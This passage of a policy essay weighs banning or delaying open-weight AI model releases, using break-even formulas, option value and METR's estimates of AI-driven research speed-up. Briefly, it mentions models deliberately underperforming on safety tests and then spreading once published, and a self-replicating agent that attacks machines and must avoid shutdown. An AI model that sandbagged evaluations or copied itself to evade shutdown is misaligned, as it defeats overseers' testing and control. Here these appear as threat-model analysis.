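All of these figures assume that AI can give attackers real help. In August 2026, Steph Guerra of RAND said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). If no open model can yet give that help, the present harm is much lower than any figure in the table.

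### Why Greenblatt would still not oppose release

Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of humanity to die from takeover and other causes. He thinks open weights help reduce this danger because they support safety research outside the AI companies and give the public a better idea of what AI can do.

His conclusion follows from the size of these numbers. Twenty percent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open releases would have to lower that expected toll by only one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths.

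Nobody could measure such a small effect, and open releases could easily raise the expected toll instead. An increase of one part in 16,000 would double the harm Greenblatt attributes to them. He says that open models may help outside researchers make AI more capable in general, which he thinks is probably bad. So his conclusion depends on his judgement that the good effects on takeover risk outweigh the bad ones, and on how likely he thinks a disaster is. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.2% of humanity would need open releases to reduce that toll by one part in 160.

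He calls release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and won't campaign for it. But he doesn't want people who worry about takeover to campaign against it either, because open models are popular and opposing them would have serious downsides. He would rather they pressed companies to test their models properly, keep their safety promises and support the screening of DNA orders. He also thinks the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

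Commenters questioned both sides of the calculation. One said that safety researchers mostly use small models, so withholding large ones would barely affect their work. Greenblatt expected these researchers to move to larger models, but he agreed that further open releases might make little difference.

Another commenter pointed out that terrorists could already do great damage without biological weapons but rarely try. Greenblatt accepted that there are few potential bioterrorists, but thought there were probably enough that someone at least slightly competent would try. He also worried that one well-publicised attack might start a wave of others, as has happened with mass shootings.

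Other objections suggest that Greenblatt underestimated the harm. A pandemic might leave governments less able to make good decisions just as powerful AI arrives. North Korea probably couldn't train a leading model but might be able to fine-tune one. A model might also deliberately do badly in its developer's safety tests, then spread on its own once its weights are published. This last possibility matters most to his calculation because even a slight increase in the risk of AI takeover would outweigh all the expected deaths from bioweapons.

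### A break-even test

Greenblatt asks whether releasing such models is good or bad overall. A government considering a ban above a compute threshold also has to ask how many of the dangerous models the ban would stop. Four quantities are enough for a simple test:

- *D* is the expected harm from open models each year.
- *c* is the share of dangerous models above the threshold.
- *b* is the share of those models that the rule actually keeps from the public.
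- *V* is the value lost each year because of the ban, including any lost safety research.

A ban is better than doing nothing if:

b × c × D > V

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of dangerous models are above the threshold (c = 0.8) and the ban stops half of those (b = 0.5). With Greenblatt's total of $100 billion to $1 trillion for D, the ban would prevent $40 billion to $400 billion of harm a year.

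But a government could also require safeguards without banning anything. If they would remove a share *s* of the harm, the ban gets credit only for what it prevents beyond that:

b × c × (1 − s) × D > V

If safeguards alone would remove 70% of the harm (s = 0.7, also an illustrative value), the ban's contribution falls to between $12 billion and $120 billion. A ban alone would remove 40% of the harm, and the two together would remove 82%.

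Greenblatt's guesses are compatible with s = 0.7. He thinks filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that much better DNA screening could remove most of it. If each independently halved the risk, together they would remove 75% of it. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were more optimistic. They expected closed weights, protection against jailbreaking and mandatory DNA screening to cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which would remove 89% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. But some of that reduction comes from keeping the weights closed, so it can't all count towards s.

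The rest of the test depends on V. Open models save their users perhaps $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion a year directly, and only some of that comes from models above a high threshold. Suppose that V is $5 billion, to leave room for higher prices and lost research. Rearranging the formula gives the share of dangerous models that the rule would have to stop:

b > V / (c × (1 − s) × D)

At the bottom of Greenblatt's range, this is 5 / (0.8 × 0.3 × 100), or about 21%. At the top, it is about 2%. So even a ban that only partly works could be worthwhile if the models are as dangerous as he thinks.

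The result is very different if there is a 10% chance that open models can give attackers real help. The expected harm is then $10 billion to $100 billion. At $100 billion, the rule would have to stop about 21% of dangerous models for its benefits to match its costs. At $10 billion, it would have to stop 208% of them, which is impossible, so its costs would exceed its benefits even if it stopped every dangerous model.

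### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and then makes three unfavourable changes together.

| Case | Harm the ban would prevent each year |
|---|---|
| Starting case (c = 0.8, b = 0.5, s = 0.7) | $12–120 billion |
| The rule stops one dangerous model in twenty (b = 0.05) | $1.2–12 billion |
| Most dangerous models are below the threshold (c = 0.3) | $4.5–45 billion |
| Safeguards work very well (s = 0.9) | $4–40 billion |
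| Safeguards don't work (s = 0) | $40–400 billion |
| Righetti's 12,000 deaths instead of 100,000 | $1.4–14 billion |
| b = 0.05, c = 0.3 and s = 0.9 together | $0.15–1.5 billion |

The low value of b is realistic if the United States acts alone, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. The value of c would also fall as training becomes more efficient.

Even these figures overstate the benefit of a partial ban, because they rest on the assumption that stopping half of the dangerous models prevents half of the harm. An attacker needs only one model, so if four equally dangerous models exist and the rule stops two, the attacker can download one of the others. The value of b should therefore measure the harm prevented, which may stay close to zero until the rule stops nearly every dangerous release. An agreement between the United States and China could prevent far more than twice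 as much harm as a rule in only one of the two countries.

The same is true of the part of s that comes from data filtering, since attackers can choose a model whose developer didn't filter the data. The part that comes from DNA screening doesn't depend on which model they choose.

V is hard to estimate because it includes the value of safety research. In the starting case, the ban prevents 12,000 deaths a year (12% of 100,000). On Greenblatt's view of takeover, this benefit would be cancelled out if the ban also prevented research that would have reduced expected deaths from takeover by about one part in 137,000. People who think takeover is very unlikely can ignore the lost research and compare the deaths prevented with the financial cost.

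The same formula works for hacking. Safeguards built into the weights do almost nothing to prevent it, so s is close to zero. With c = 0.8, b = 0.5 and V = $5 billion, a ban would be worthwhile if open models caused more than $12.5 billion of extra damage a year. That is much less than Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons, but nobody has measured how much of the recent rise in attacks open models caused.

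### The value of waiting

The test treats a ban as a one-time choice, but a government can also hold a model back while it learns more. When publication is irreversible, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

Suppose a model will be useful for 18 months, and publishing its weights is worth $2 billion a year, or $3 billion in all. There is some chance the model is dangerous, and if it is, publishing it would cause $60 billion of expected harm. Testers can find out in six months, but delaying publication until then would lose a third of the benefit.

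| Choice | Expected result if the chance of danger is 10% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −$3 billion | +$2.4 billion |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |
| Hold for six months, then publish if safe | +$1.8 billion | +$2 billion |

Waiting is clearly the best choice if the chance of danger is 10%, but publishing now is better if it is 1%. The two options are equal at about 1.7%. These results assume that testers catch every dangerous model. If they caught only nine out of ten, the value of waiting at a 10% chance of danger would fall from $1.8 billion to about $1.2 billion, which is still better than the alternatives.

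A hold is valuable only for what testers learn during it. If nobody runs useful tests, it costs $1 billion and brings no benefit. A hold that lasts 18 months is equivalent to a ban.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If Greenblatt is right that open models help researchers prevent an AI takeover, a delay could make their research come too late. Similarly, a patient may die before a treatment arrives. The fact that nobody can recall published weights therefore favours a short delay, but it doesn't show that a longer one is always safer.

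Astral Codex Ten argues the opposite, for waiting before imposing a ban. On this view, governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after they happen. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Someone may then kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and governments will ban open models in response, long before anyone can wipe out a town. Campaigning for a ban now would use up political support and fail anyway.

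Astral Codex Ten also gives the best reply to this argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that no small attack may come first. The historical record bears this out. A database that Righetti cites lists 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in any given year is:

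1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%

If AI went from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous within a year, there would be about a two-in-three chance that nobody tried to get a biological weapon in that time. Astral Codex Ten expects AI to make attempts more common too, and hacking to alarm governments first. But AI-assisted attacks have risen sharply since September 2026, and the American government has not banned open models.

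### What would change Greenblatt's mind

Greenblatt supports open release, but he thinks open weights will probably become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He also thinks release becomes more clearly bad if models can greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, though he is less sure about this.

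The most direct evidence about AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers.

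These figures aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 1.5, because a model can improve through more compute as well as better algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply that better algorithms normally provide about half of the yearly gain, if compute grows fivefold a year. If the compute half kept its old pace, the other half must account for all of the acceleration. Crediting AI with 80% of it gives:

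speed-up of algorithms due to AI ≈ 1 + 1.5 × (METR's figure − 1)

METR's central figure of 2 then implies that AI made algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast, and its figure of 1.4 implies 1.6 times as fast. Both exceed Greenblatt's limit, but the lowest estimate, 1.1, is well below it. The conversion is rough and assumes that progress on benchmarks reflects progress in research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section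 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The assessment also concerns a closed developer that has skilled staff, enormous computing resources and the use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Someone who downloads an open model gets only that model. Even at Anthropic, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

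Open models also seem further behind in some kinds of research than in hacking. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark describes a test in which an AI agent had to measure the properties of a material using a simulator that might be wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, and open-weight models failed completely. If open models trailed by the four to seven months AISI measured for hacking, then between about March and May 2027 they could match the abilities METR studied, but the simulator test suggests it could take longer.

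There is less evidence that models can sustain themselves. Clark also describes research on a self-replicating AI agent whose complete attacks succeeded about 37% of the time. At that rate, a copy that attacked three machines would produce slightly more than one new copy on average, enough to keep spreading if defenders did nothing. To survive for long, the agent would also have to find computing power and avoid being shut down. Clark suggests using the same test on future open-weight models.

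Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that large companies and governments probably wouldn't want to publish models this capable, so campaigners needn't spend much effort on stopping them. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 after a delay of only two weeks, despite the model's hacking ability, which is a reason to doubt that guess.
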